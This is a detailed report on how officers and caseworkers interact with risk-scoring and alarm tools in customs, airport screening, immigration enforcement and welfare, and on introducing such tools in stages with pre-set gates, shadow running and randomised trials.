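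The third option is to make the right to override depend on an officer's record. The bail study gives some support for this, because judges' results in the first half of their cases had a correlation of 0.64 with their results in the second half, after the researchers allowed for chance. Experience and the number of overrides would be poor substitutes for a record, since neither predicted skill.

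But the researchers also say that their estimates for individual judges are mostly too imprecise to identify who is good. The usual remedy is to pull each officer's result towards the average for all officers, and to pull harder when there are few cases. With $r$ for the officer's own success rate, $m$ for the average, $n$ for the number of overrides and $\tau$ for the spread of true skill among officers, the adjusted rate is

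$$m + w\,(r - m), \qquad w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + m(1-m)/n}.$$

Suppose 15% of the consignments that the port's officers add by override are illicit, compared with 20% of the tool's selections that they displace, and officers' true success rates have a spread of 5 percentage points. If one officer has a success rate of 30% after 20 overrides, the adjusted rate is about 19%, still slightly below the tool's 20%. If the officer has the same success rate after 100 overrides, the adjusted rate is about 25%, and the port has reasonable grounds for letting this officer overrule the tool freely.

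Officers with weaker records could still override the tool if a colleague agreed. If the port took away their right to override completely, they could never show that they had improved, because they would make no new overrides. The tool would also have replaced them in that decision.

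## How officers respond to alarms and recommendations

Officers who can overrule a tool can make two kinds of mistake. They can ignore a correct alarm, for example by clearing a bag that the tool marked as containing a bomb. They can also trust a wrong output, either by acting on a false alarm or by clearing a case because the tool wrongly raised no alarm.

Psychologists use two rates to measure how people respond to an alarm system. *Compliance* is the share of alarms that a person acts on. *Reliance* is the share of cases without an alarm that the person lets through. People who have experienced many false alarms often stop acting on true ones too, which researchers call the *cry-wolf effect* or alarm fatigue. Trusting wrong outputs is a form of automation bias, and a person who misses something because the tool missed it commits an *omission error*.

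### Why one tool can cause both errors

About three in four of the port's flags are wrong, and 99.6% of its unflagged consignments contain nothing illicit. Officers therefore learn from daily experience that they are usually right to dismiss a flag and almost always right to pass an unflagged consignment. An officer who always did both would open no consignments and let all 200 illicit ones through.

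Officers soon learn of a false alarm but seldom of a missed consignment, so the absence of an alarm looks even safer to them than it is.

A better tool gives officers less reason to ignore its flags, but it also makes them more tempted to skip checking the consignments it doesn't flag. With the supplier's improved version, 48% of flags are correct. Only 20 of the 9,624 unflagged consignments are illicit, about half the earlier rate, so checking them seems even more pointless.

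Ignoring alarms can be reasonable. An officer who wants to be right as often as possible, and has no other information, should dismiss any alarm with a precision below 50%. But this is a bad policy for the port, where a missed consignment costs a hundred times as much as an unnecessary opening.

### Airport screeners and explosives alarms

Much of the experimental evidence about working officers comes from a group of researchers in Switzerland who test professional airport screeners on simulated X-ray images. The experiments use an explosives detection system, which draws a red frame around any part of an image that might contain explosives. An airport can use the system in two ways. In *on-screen alarm resolution*, the screener studies the framed area and decides whether the bag needs a search. Under *automated decision*, every bag with an alarm goes to a second search, where staff test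 it for traces of explosive or open it by hand.

*Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage* (Hättenschwiler et al., 2018) compared these two arrangements with screening without a tool. Automated decision detected the most explosives but produced slightly more false alarms, though the researchers considered the number acceptable for an airport. Screeners with about a year's experience benefited substantially from the tool. Experienced screeners already detected bombs well, and the tool helped them only with bare explosives. The two groups worked at different airports and were not equally used to such aids, so experience may not explain the whole difference.

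*Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance* (Huegli, 2021) summarises the group's next experiment, which varied the quality of the alarms given to 122 screeners. When the tool had a 20% false alarm rate and a precision of 0.3, screeners ignored about half of the true alarms on difficult targets. Compliance depended on precision. The researchers recommended giving screeners clear instructions on how to respond to alarms whenever a tool's precision is below 0.5, which would include the port's tool.

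A later experiment measured both errors in the same people. In *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty*, Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2022) analysed results from 98 screeners looking for bombs, guns and knives inside electronic devices such as notebook computers and kettles. One group worked without the tool on devices in separate trays. A second group used the tool on devices in the same trays, and a third used it on devices packed inside bags, where they are harder to examine. The screeners had 15 seconds per image. They knew the tool's error rates and had practised with it on 56 images.

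The tool framed 12 of the 16 bombs and raised 34 false alarms, so 26% of its alarms were correct, almost the same as at the port. The two groups that had the tool responded as follows:

| | Devices in trays | Devices in bags |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms that screeners ignored | 42% | 54% |
| False alarms that screeners acted on | 13% | 8% |
| Bombs without an alarm that screeners missed | 60% | 82% |

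Together, the screeners and the tool found roughly half of the bombs in trays and 40% of those in bags. Searching every bag with an alarm would have found 75%. Screeners were more likely to dismiss true alarms and to miss bombs the tool hadn't flagged when the images were harder, probably because a screener who can't interpret an image can't confirm a true alarm or notice a missing one.

These screeners could partly distinguish true alarms from false ones. With devices in trays, they acted on 58% of true alarms and 13% of false ones, so about 61% of the alarms they acted on were true, compared with 26% of all alarms. Recovering the roughly five true alarms that each screener dismissed would have meant searching about 30 more harmless trays, which is a small burden in an experiment where 4% of images contain a bomb. At a real checkpoint, bombs are so rare that staff would search a huge number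 of harmless bags for each one, but each search is quick and a missed bomb could bring down an aircraft. Huegli and colleagues therefore recommend automated decision.

The port can't open every flagged consignment, since it has 650 flags and only 300 openings. If its officers judged flags as accurately as the screeners judged trays, they would order about 157 openings and find 93 illicit consignments. Using the other 143 openings on flags they had dismissed would bring the total to about 112. Opening the 300 highest-scoring consignments finds 120. Letting officers dismiss alarms therefore helps at a port only if they judge them more accurately than the screeners did.

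The omission errors are harder to interpret. Huegli and colleagues attribute them to over-reliance on the tool, but the measure counts every bomb that screeners missed when the tool gave no alarm, whatever the reason. The screeners who had no tool found fewer bombs in trays than those who had one. Many of these bombs were hard to see, so some of the 60% would probably have got through anyway. To isolate the effect of a wrong all-clear, researchers would have to compare how often screeners find the same bombs with and without the all-clear.

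Asking officers whether they trust a tool reveals little about how they respond to its alarms, so surveys can't replace this kind of measurement. In the 2022 experiment, screeners' answers to a 12-item questionnaire about their trust in the tool had no significant correlation with either compliance or reliance.

### What the alarm shows

Designers often mark the region that caused an alarm, as Lithuania's DIRVA system does with a box. The mark shows an officer where to look, which saves time and makes the alarm easier to check. It can also draw attention away from the rest of the image.

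Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, compared the two kinds of error in a final sample of 99 professional screeners. In a *miscue*, the tool frames a harmless object while the real threat is elsewhere in the same image. The tool had the same hit rate and the same number of wrong alarms for everyone. In one group, all the wrong alarms fell on harmless bags. In another, they were all miscues on bags containing a gun or knife. A third group had some of each.

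Screeners who received miscues had a detection rate for knives about 8 percentage points lower. The drop was smaller for guns, which are easier to recognise. The tool looked only for explosives, so its mistakes made screeners worse at finding threats it was not designed to detect. This may happen because people stop searching after they have checked the area the tool marked. Huegli and colleagues also cite eye-tracking research in which people mainly inspected the marked areas. They expect the effect to be larger at real checkpoints, because 24% of their images contained a threat and far fewer real bags do.

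The bombs in this experiment were easier to find than those hidden inside electronics. The tool framed only 75% of them, but screeners in every group detected 90% to 93%, so they must have found most of the unframed ones themselves. A wrong all-clear does much less damage when officers can do the task without the tool.

Huegli and colleagues conclude that every bag with an alarm should go to a second search, while the screener still inspects the whole image for guns, knives and bombs that the tool missed. The screener then no longer has to decide whether the alarm is correct and can concentrate on what the tool cannot do. A port whose tool marks suspicious regions could similarly ask the analyst to inspect the whole container image before the marks appear, or to confirm afterwards that they have checked the rest of it.

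An alarm can also show how confident the tool is. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, compared plain messages ("Danger" and "Safe") with graded ones that added "Warning" and "Possible safe" for less certain cases. The participants were graduate students in a simulated subway checkpoint. Zhou measured their *sensitivity*, which is calculated from the hit rate $H$ and false alarm rate $F$ as

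$$d' = z(H) - z(F),$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A higher value means a better separation of dangerous bags from safe ones, whatever the person's general readiness to raise an alarm.

When the tool was right 90% of the time, students did worse with graded messages than with plain ones. Their sensitivity with graded messages was 1.87, while the tool alone would have scored 2.56. With plain messages, students using the tool beat the tool alone by about 70% when the tool was right 70% of the time, but by 11% when it was right 90% of the time.

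The second pattern fits the wider research on people and AI. The first pattern needs a larger test before an agency relies on it, because each accuracy level had only six participants. Zhou also excluded a participant for being less accurate than the tool, assuming he had misunderstood or ignored the instructions. Doing worse than the tool was one of the outcomes under study, so excluding him may have made people look better than they were. The fact-checking experiment, which had far more participants, found that three graded signals worked about as well as exact probabilities.

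### Judging before seeing the score

Another design asks officers to record their own judgement first, then shows them the tool's output and lets them revise. The officer has to examine the case before there is anything to copy. It also produces a record that separates the two errors:

- Over-trust is the share of correct first judgements that officers abandon after a wrong output.
- Under-trust is the share of wrong first judgements that they keep after a correct output.

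Suppose analysts at the port judge 1,000 images in this way, and later inspections establish the correct answer for each. The tool is wrong on 100 images that the analysts first judged correctly, and they switch to its answer on 30. It is right on 80 images that they first judged wrongly, and they keep their own answer on 40. Over-trust is 30% and under-trust is 50%. The tool has led analysts to correct 40 wrong answers and make 30 correct ones wrong, a net gain of only ten. A log of final decisions alone would show how often analysts agreed with the tool, but not how often they changed their answers because of it.

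The screening experiments showed the alarm together with the image, so they provide no direct evidence that the order matters. Having officers judge the image before they see the alarm may also have drawbacks. Officers who have already answered "not suspicious" may defend that answer against a correct alarm, which would make the first error worse. On images as hard as the packed bags in the 2022 experiment, the first judgement may be of little use. An analyst with 30 seconds per wagon also doesn't have time to judge twice.

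A port could start by asking officers for first judgements on a random sample of images, which would be enough to estimate both rates. It should extend the practice only if over-trust is the larger problem.

### Limiting the number of alarms

If officers ignore alarms because most are false, raising fewer of them may catch more violations. Instead of raising alarms for 650 consignments, of which 160 are illicit, the port's tool could raise them for only the 200 highest-scoring ones, of which 100 are illicit. Precision would rise from about 25% to 50%. If officers act on half of the true alarms at the lower precision, as the screeners did with difficult targets at a precision of 30%, they find 80 illicit consignments. With only 200 alarms, they find more than 80 if they act on over 80% of the true ones.

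The finding that compliance rises with precision supports this approach, but the rise from 50% to over 80% is a guess that the port would need to test. The 60 illicit consignments that lose their alarms would join the cases in which officers rely on the absence of an alarm, so the port should send them to officers for reading as a separate group, without an alarm.

A fixed quota of alarms per shift is a cruder version of the same idea. It keeps the workload predictable, but on a day with many suspicious consignments the tool would have to suppress alarms that it would raise on a quiet day. A quota based on how many alarms officers can examine properly makes sense if the port also records the suppressed alarms, so that managers can see when they have too few officers.

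Some false alarms recur because nobody corrects the data behind them. The ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* (2026) describes Helios, a watchlist system that Britain's interior ministry introduced in October 2024. Under the old system, a dedicated team corrected wrong records in real time. Helios had no dedicated way to report them, and staff were instructed to leave personal information out of their reports, which made it virtually impossible to identify the record. In the first ten days, staff sent 87 correction requests to the old team, which could no longer make changes.

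Inaccurate records led officers to wrongly detain people for extra checks. If an officer recognises a false alarm but can't correct the record, the next officer must either stop the same traveller again or start ignoring the list. A working process for correcting records reduces false alarms without raising the alarm threshold, so it doesn't reduce detections.

### Inserting artificial threats

Airports also add artificial threats to screeners' work. *Threat image projection* inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. In covert tests, people carry simulated weapons through the checkpoint. According to Huegli and colleagues, the two methods together raise the share of bags with a threat to about 2–4%.

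Airports show screeners artificial threats to sustain their attention and measure their performance. The practice may sustain attention, since people tend to overlook rare targets. This is a reasonable inference, but real bombs are far too rare to test whether screeners who see more artificial threats also find more real ones. Because the airport knows where it put each artificial threat, it can calculate a hit rate, which it could not do from ordinary work.

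Measurement takes patience, though. A screener who sees 600 bags in a shift, 2% of them with an artificial threat, gets 12 tests. If the screener's true hit rate is 80%, the standard error after one shift is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{12}} \approx 12 \text{ percentage points}.$$

After 20 shifts it falls to under 3 points. A supervisor who reprimands someone for one bad day is mostly reacting to chance.

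An agency that uses a detection tool also has to decide whether its alarms should cover the artificial threats. Screeners learn to check only the frames if the tool always frames these threats, and to ignore the frames if it never does. The tool should therefore frame artificial threats about as often as it frames real ones. With a hit rate of 75%, it would frame 180 of 240 artificial bombs and leave 60 unframed. The agency can then measure ignored alarms by the share of framed bombs that screeners miss, and omission errors by the share of unframed bombs they miss.

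A port could do something similar with archived images of past seizures, provided the system reveals the test before anyone sends inspectors to a wagon. The archive would contain only kinds of smuggling that officers had already caught, so good results on it wouldn't prove that officers could spot new ones. In casework, the closest equivalent of an undetected bomb is a wrong recommendation that the caseworker accepts. An agency could insert a few recommendations that it knows to be wrong and stop them before they affect anyone.

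### The Home Office's IPIC tool

A screen can also push people towards one answer by making the other more work. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) in immigration enforcement. From the department's account in the ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), the process works like this:

1. A "business rule" selects records that meet certain conditions and recommends what immigration action to consider next.
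2. Managers can narrow the selection according to operational priorities.
3. IPIC lists the results in order of priority.
4. A caseworker accepts or rejects each recommendation.
5. If the caseworker accepts, the action still has to go into the main casework system before anything happens.

The Home Office says IPIC was not trained on data, so it is a set of written rules rather than a machine-learning model. It can still produce automation bias, because that depends on how people treat a recommendation rather than how the software produced it.

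The campaign group Privacy International obtained documents about the tool after a year of freedom of information requests. The group's *Automating the hostile environment* describes two differences between accepting and rejecting the tool's recommendations. Caseworkers must explain a rejection but not an acceptance, and they have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. The group argued that staff with heavy backlogs would find it easier to approve recommendations than to examine them.

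Privacy International filed a complaint with the ICO on 18 August 2025. Its *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government* argues that "design nudges" and unclear guidance make human review inadequate. The complaint also covers a second tool, which recommends whether people on immigration bail should keep wearing a GPS ankle tag. Reviewers can only accept or reject its recommendation, and an automatic "harm score" sets the minimum time on the tag. Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement* reports that the Home Office used this tool in more than 1,700 reviews over 80 days in 2023. Privacy International asked the ICO to order the Home Office to stop processing data with both tools, or at least to make them comply with the law.

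The Home Office doesn't appear to have answered the complaint in public. Earlier, in the freedom of information case that the ICO decided in November 2024, it said that IPIC only makes recommendations, that there are no targets for accepting or rejecting them, and that it encourages staff to reject any they consider inappropriate. Every year it checks a random sample of data from each feature or rule. It also said IPIC does not recommend whether to grant bail or remove someone. Privacy International counters that training materials mention recommendations about bail conditions and "returns", meaning deportations.

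The ICO accepted the Home Office's account in that case when it ruled that the department could withhold parts of its documents, but it didn't test whether caseworkers' review was meaningful. Computer Weekly reported that the ICO was investigating the 2025 complaint, and no decision appears to have followed by early December 2026. The ICO's November 2026 reprimand over Helios concerned a different system. *Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, 2026), a report for the Open Rights Group, still lists IPIC among the tools that the Home Office is trialling or using.

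### Giving reasons for both choices

There is a good argument for asking why caseworkers reject recommendations, because their reasons can reveal a faulty rule. The trouble is that asking only about rejections makes them more expensive. Let $w$ be the caseworker's estimate of the chance that a recommendation is wrong, $v$ the value the caseworker places on getting the decision right, and $r$ the effort of writing an explanation. Rejecting is worth the trouble only if

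$$wv - r > (1-w)v, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad w > \frac{1}{2} + \frac{r}{2v}.$$

If the burden of explaining a rejection is 40% as large as the value a caseworker places on a right decision, the caseworker will reject only recommendations that seem at least 70% likely to be wrong. If no explanation were required, the threshold would be 50%. This is a simplified model, and the Home Office encourages caseworkers to reject recommendations, which may offset part of the effect. Comparing the acceptance rate for each type of recommendation with how often later checks find that type wrong would show how much of the effect remains.

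Giving caseworkers longer to change a rejection than an acceptance is harder to defend. If accepting a recommendation has no effect until the caseworker enters it in another system, the Home Office could allow the same time to withdraw an acceptance.

Requiring reasons for accepting a recommendation as well as for rejecting one adds $r$ to each side and returns the threshold to 50%, but it takes much more time. If caseworkers handle 1,000 recommendations, reject 100, and spend three minutes on each explanation, explaining only the rejections takes five hours, while explaining every decision takes 50. Caseworkers who have to write 900 reasons for agreeing will soon paste in the same sentence each time.

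A random sample avoids most of that work. If the system prompts caseworkers for reasons in a random 10% of cases, regardless of which button they pressed, both choices again take the same expected effort and the total stays at five hours. The sample would contain about 90 acceptances. If 3% of all acceptances had no support in the file, the chance of the sample containing none of them would be only about 6%. Somebody has to check the explanations against the files, and each explanation should cite a fact that the recommendation doesn't display, so that caseworkers can't simply copy from it.

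Sampling also loses nine-tenths of the explanations for rejections, which are the ones that help fix the rules. Letting caseworkers click a reason from a short list, equally long for accepting and rejecting, would keep much of that information with little effort. For decisions that can lead to detention or removal, the Home Office should require written reasons every time, at least for accepting. The extra effort would make caseworkers slower to accept, which is safer when a wrong acceptance could get someone detained or removed.

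## Introducing a tool in stages

An agency that has just bought a tool doesn't know how well it will work on the agency's own cases, or what officers will do with its output. It can limit the damage from a bad tool by increasing the tool's influence in stages, with a *gate* before each new stage. A gate is a measure and a threshold that the agency fixes before it sees any results. The port could use five stages:

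| Stage | Result that opens the next stage | Result that stops the project |
|---|---|---|
| Tests on past cases | The tool ranks recent consignments better than a simple rule, such as each importer's past violation rate | It does no better than the simple rule |
| Shadow running: the tool scores live consignments, but officers neither see nor use its output | Live results match the tests on every main route and cargo type | Live results fall well short, and nobody can find and fix the cause |
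| Advice to some officers, chosen at random | Officers with the advice find more illicit consignments per 100 openings than officers without it | There is no gain by the end of the planned trial |
| Advice to all officers | The gain lasts, and random openings show very few violations in the clear band | The gain disappears |
| Automatic clearing of the clear band | No further stage, but random openings continue | Violations exceed the limit, and the band goes back to officers |

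Medical researchers recommend a similar order. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, a review of tools for choosing heart-rhythm drugs, lists six steps, from tests on past records through silent running and a randomised trial to monitoring after adoption.

### Past cases and shadow running

Testing a tool on past cases takes only days and puts nobody at risk, so it is the easiest way to reject a bad one. But it can't show how the tool would perform on consignments that nobody opened, or reveal faults that appear only with live data.

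*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a fault of that kind at a children's hospital in Toronto. The team's model used ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys to predict which would need surgery. They measured its AUC, the chance that it gives a kidney that needed surgery a higher score than one that didn't. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. The model's AUC was 0.90 on a random fifth of the past images, which the team had kept out of training.

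The team then ran the model on new patients for several months without showing doctors the predictions, and the AUC fell to 0.50. At the chosen cut-off, the model marked every kidney as needing surgery. The new patients were younger, and the proportion of left and right kidneys had changed, but allowing for both raised the AUC only to 0.51. The main cause was the file format, since the training images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. Once the team saved the new images as JPEGs, the AUC rose to 0.84.

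Tests on the old files could not have found this fault, because the files were all in the same format. The score of 0.84 was also slightly inflated, since the team had tried several fixes on the same patients. Kwong and colleagues therefore retrained the model and ran it silently on a new group of patients, where it scored 0.92.

Shadow running also helps an agency choose the tool's settings. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a British hospital tool whose output stayed hidden from radiologists while the evaluators used the results to configure it. At the port, managers could check how many consignments would fall into each band on a busy day, and whether the scores arrive before the trucks leave.

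A port learns less from shadow running, because many of the tool's picks are never opened. If officers open 300 consignments and only 100 of those are among the tool's top 300, nobody learns what was in the tool's other 200 picks. The port could add some of the tool's picks to the day's list without saying where they came from, as the restaurant pilot did, but the tool would then affect which traders are inspected.

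Shadow running also cannot show what officers do with the advice. *Dimensions of Human-Machine Combination*, a review of decision tools in medicine, treats whether people respond to the tool as the crucial difference between kinds of test, because only a test in which they do can show whether the combination of person and tool works.

### Advice to some officers, chosen at random

If an agency gives a tool to volunteers first, it can't separate the tool's effect from differences between officers, because those who volunteer may already be better at the job. Random assignment makes the officers who get the tool and those who don't alike on average.

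Madagascar's customs service tested advice written by human risk analysts over 14 weeks in 2018 and 2019, as described in *Does Better Information Curb Customs Fraud?* (Chalendard, Duhaut and colleagues, 2020). Each working day, a computer picked 24 high-risk import declarations at random, and the analysts had to write detailed comments on at least 18 of them. Ideally, each comment included a suggested price, references to earlier shipments and instructions on what to check. Where inspectors had no other valuation advice, the comments raised the share of declarations they reported as fraudulent by 3.1 percentage points and tax revenue by about 1%.

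Only comments with specific figures or references to earlier shipments made a significant difference. These details weren't randomly assigned, so this is weaker evidence than the main result, but it suggests that a tool should give officers something they can check. The gain in tax was also smaller on declarations with a lot of money at stake, which Chalendard and colleagues attribute to corruption. A gate based only on the number of fraud reports would miss this, so the port should also measure the value of what officers find.

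A field experiment can also show that a tool is worse than the officers it was meant to help. In Senegal, inspectors chose half of a year's tax audits and a risk-scoring algorithm chose the other half. *Algorithms and Bureaucrats*, by Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, found that staff were 17 percentage points less likely to carry out the algorithm's audits, which detected 47% less evasion. Another Senegalese tax study, *Discretion versus algorithms* (Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr, 2026), favoured the algorithm, so an agency can't safely rely on results even from a neighbouring office.

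Choosing officers at random needs more officers than many agencies have. Suppose a city's health inspectors find a serious violation on 20% of visits, and the city wants a good chance (80%) of detecting a rise to 25%. It needs about 1,100 visits in each group if every visit counts as separate evidence. But visits by one inspector resemble each other, because some inspectors are stricter than others. If $k$ inspectors make $m$ visits each, and a share $\rho$ of the variation in results comes from differences between inspectors, their visits are worth only

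$$\frac{km}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With ten inspectors in each group, 300 visits each and $\rho = 0.02$, the 3,000 visits in a group are worth about 430. More visits barely help, since ten inspectors can never provide the equivalent of more than 500.

A small agency should therefore randomise cases or days, so that each officer works both with and without the tool. Grimon and Mills randomised families in their child-protection trial, and a family stayed in its original group if someone reported it again. If each new report had led to a new draw, many families in the comparison group would eventually have had a score. Officers can carry habits between cases with the tool and cases without it, which is the weakness of this design. If social workers learned from the scores to ask better questions about every family, the trial understated the tool's benefit.

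### Advice to all officers

A successful trial may not predict how well a tool works once everyone has it. The clearest warning comes from colonoscopy, where software marks possible growths on the doctor's screen. Early trials were promising. *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting* then compared colonoscopy with and without the software in 497 patients at seven hospitals. Experienced doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 38.4% of patients with the tool and 37.7% without it. *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices* reports a similar result for ten doctors, each with more than ten years' experience, using a different system, with rates of 34.5% with the tool and 32.9% without it.

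Neither difference is statistically significant. Both trials were too small to rule out a modest benefit, and other systems have done better. Experienced doctors may have less to gain, as the experienced airport screeners did. A port that ran its trial with recent recruits should expect a smaller gain among its veterans.

The port can check by continuing to handle a small random share of consignments, perhaps 5%, without the advice. If it gives officers the advice on every consignment, it can only compare this year with last year, and smuggling may have changed in the meantime. Officers' habits will also change over the years.

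### Opening 3,000 cleared consignments

Before the port clears its lowest band automatically, it needs to know how many violations the band contains. Suppose the limit is 0.1%, or one consignment in 1,000. Officers open $n$ consignments chosen at random from the band and find nothing. If the true violation rate were $p$, the chance of that result would be $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives

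$$p \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Finding nothing in $n$ openings therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about $3/n$. To get under 0.1%, the port needs 3,000 clean openings, which takes 100 days at 30 a day.

The port's clear band actually holds 20 illicit consignments in 8,500, or 0.24%. Officers would find about seven in 3,000 openings, on average, and the chance of finding none is below one in 1,000. The gate would almost certainly hold the tool back, probably early, because the first find would come after about 425 openings, or two weeks, on average.

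Each consignment opened for the audit takes the place of one from the bottom of the tool's top 300, where about 15% are illicit. In a full audit, the port therefore misses about 450 illicit consignments it would otherwise have found, or about 64 if the audit ends after 425 openings. That is a large loss for a strict limit. By the costs in the port example, opening a consignment is worthwhile only if its chance of being illicit exceeds 1%, and a 1% limit would need only 300 clean openings. A stricter limit is still reasonable because officers stop looking at a band once it clears automatically, and smugglers who work out what gets through can send more of their goods that way.

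The strict gate will also reject some good tools. If the true rate were 0.05%, half the limit, the port would get through 3,000 openings without a find only 22% of the time. Allowing up to two finds in 6,300 openings would give the same assurance and pass this tool 39% of the time, but the audit would take 210 days. The port has to choose between these rules before it starts, because extending the audit whenever officers find something would give a bad tool extra chances to pass.

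The calculation also assumes that officers find any contraband in the consignments they open. If they miss half of it, 3,000 clean openings show only that the rate is below 0.2%. As with calibration, a low overall rate can hide a high rate on one route. If 100 of the 8,500 cleared consignments came by a route where 5% were illicit, random openings would include only about one consignment from that route every three days, so the port should audit a suspect route separately.

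After a failed audit, the port can lower the cut-off so that the tool clears fewer consignments. It then needs to audit the narrower band by opening a new set of consignments.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam took a welfare tool through several of these stages and then stopped it. Caseworkers in the city checked benefit applications for irregularities and sent suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank records, summon applicants or visit their homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

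In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first sorting. The city wanted fewer investigations, a higher share of them justified, and less bias. An internal document projected savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 people spared debt collection.

Amsterdam's welfare fraud model scored each application on 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets and previous benefits, and flagged applications that scored above 0.56. It did not use gender, nationality or age. The city trained it on about 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* points out that over half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers had flagged only around 7% of people.

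The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff re-investigated the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants, so this was close to shadow running. To measure bias, the city compared what share of all applicants in each group the model wrongly flagged. That share was 17.7% for people without Dutch nationality and 13.7% for Dutch nationals. Applicants with a non-Western nationality were nearly twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women.

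Another measure would have given the opposite result. Among those flagged, 39.6% of Dutch applicants had done nothing to warrant an investigation, compared with 33.3% of other applicants. The city chose its measure because needless investigations cause harm, which is a sensible reason. An agency has to choose its measure before it sees the results. Otherwise, it can pick whichever one its tool passes.

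The city then reweighted the training data. Among past applications that had warranted investigation, it gave more weight to those from people with a Western nationality and less to those from people with a non-Western one. Among the rest, it did the opposite. This weakened the link the model had learned between background and suspicion. The gap by nationality largely disappeared, and the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests.

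A live pilot followed from April to July 2023, according to the *Researchworthiness* entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, although other accounts give August as the end date. The model labelled incoming applications. An enforcement officer checked whether each flagged application deserved investigation, a colleague investigated those that did, and a third employee made the final decision. Staff had training and written instructions to guard against automation bias.

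The model assessed nearly 1,600 applications in the pilot. The bias returned in the opposite direction. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than others, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Accounts of its effectiveness conflict. Lighthouse Reports, which had the city run its tests on the pilot data, found that investigations increased while the chance that a flagged application warranted one barely changed. It suspects that the cut-off was too low, which would be consistent with the model having been trained on a far higher proportion of suspicious cases than occurred in practice. The city reports on Openresearch.amsterdam that the model appeared to do better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive.

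The pilot's design makes this dispute hard to settle. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' sorting, so there was no comparison group. According to the Pulitzer Center account, however, a person reviewed the same applications in parallel. If no one did, both verdicts on effectiveness rest on comparing the pilot with an earlier period. Sending a random half of the applications to caseworkers would have avoided the problem.

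The pilot may also have been too small to measure bias. If it covered 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 10% of the men, a rate 22% higher for women would be 12.2%. That gap of 2.2 points has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so it could easily be due to chance. Detecting it reliably would take about 3,200 applications from each sex, four times as many as in the pilot. If the model wrongly flagged 30% of the men, the same 22% difference would be much stronger evidence of bias. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted another 12 months of testing, which is about what the 10% figure implies.

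Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project in November 2023 because the city could not be certain that the model didn't discriminate. The city council agreed the following April. In March 2022, a council of benefit recipients and their advocates had advised the city to stop, arguing that the tool threatened citizens' rights and was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city estimated that it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 for a consultancy.

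Stopping was defensible, and introducing the tool in stages limited the harm. But the city apparently used the reweighted model on live applicants without first doing another silent run, like Toronto's, on new applications. Such a run might have exposed the reversed bias before anyone faced an investigation.

Certainty was also an impossible standard, since no sample can prove that a difference is exactly zero. Rotterdam applied a similar standard when it dropped its improved welfare model because it could not rule out bias, according to the Algorithm Register's *reexamining benefit recipients* entry. A usable gate would set a largest acceptable gap and compare the tool with the existing process. Amsterdam went back to relying on its caseworkers, although they were themselves more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

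### The order in India

Indian Customs began work on its X-ray image analysis in 2022, with a team of risk analysts and developers. According to Utpat and colleagues, the service first decides what it most needs to detect, checks its scanners and software, and looks for suitable models. It then collects and labels images, trains and tests the models, and deploys them. Image analysts in the field report on the models' performance, and the service periodically evaluates and updates them.

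Starting from priorities is a strength, because a service that starts from whatever data it has can end up with a tool for a minor problem. Unlike the port, Utpat and colleagues go straight from testing to deployment, with no shadow running or randomised comparison. They report better detection and several notable seizures, such as cigarettes in cargo declared as air fresheners. The seizures show that the system can help, but without figures for officers working without the models, it is unclear how many of them officers would have made anyway.

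A silent run would be especially useful in India. Images of some contraband are scarce, so developers can train models on artificial threats like those shown to airport screeners, but a model that recognises these may do worse on real smuggling. Indian scanners also don't yet use the World Customs Organization's common image format, and a change of format alone made the Toronto model fail. Running each model silently for a few weeks on every type of scanner would cost little.

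### Objections to going slowly

A pilot may make a tool look better than it is, because staff work harder when they know someone is watching. Researchers call this the *Hawthorne effect*, and *Computer-aided polyp detection and characterisation systems to support colonoscopy* raises it as a concern about the colonoscopy trials. A randomised comparison removes much of the problem because observers watch both groups, but officers may still try especially hard when they have the new tool. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy for Colorectal Lesion Detection* notes that one trial dealt with this by giving the comparison group a sham system. A port could show its comparison group meaningless alarms, but officers would waste inspections on them.

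To isolate the effect of monitoring, the Madagascar trial gave inspectors no extra information on some declarations, only a message that auditors would check their work. They scanned more shipments but did not detect more fraud or collect more tax. This suggests that monitoring changes visible effort more than results, although the group had only about 200 declarations and nobody announced penalties for poor work. Officers who expect real consequences might respond more.

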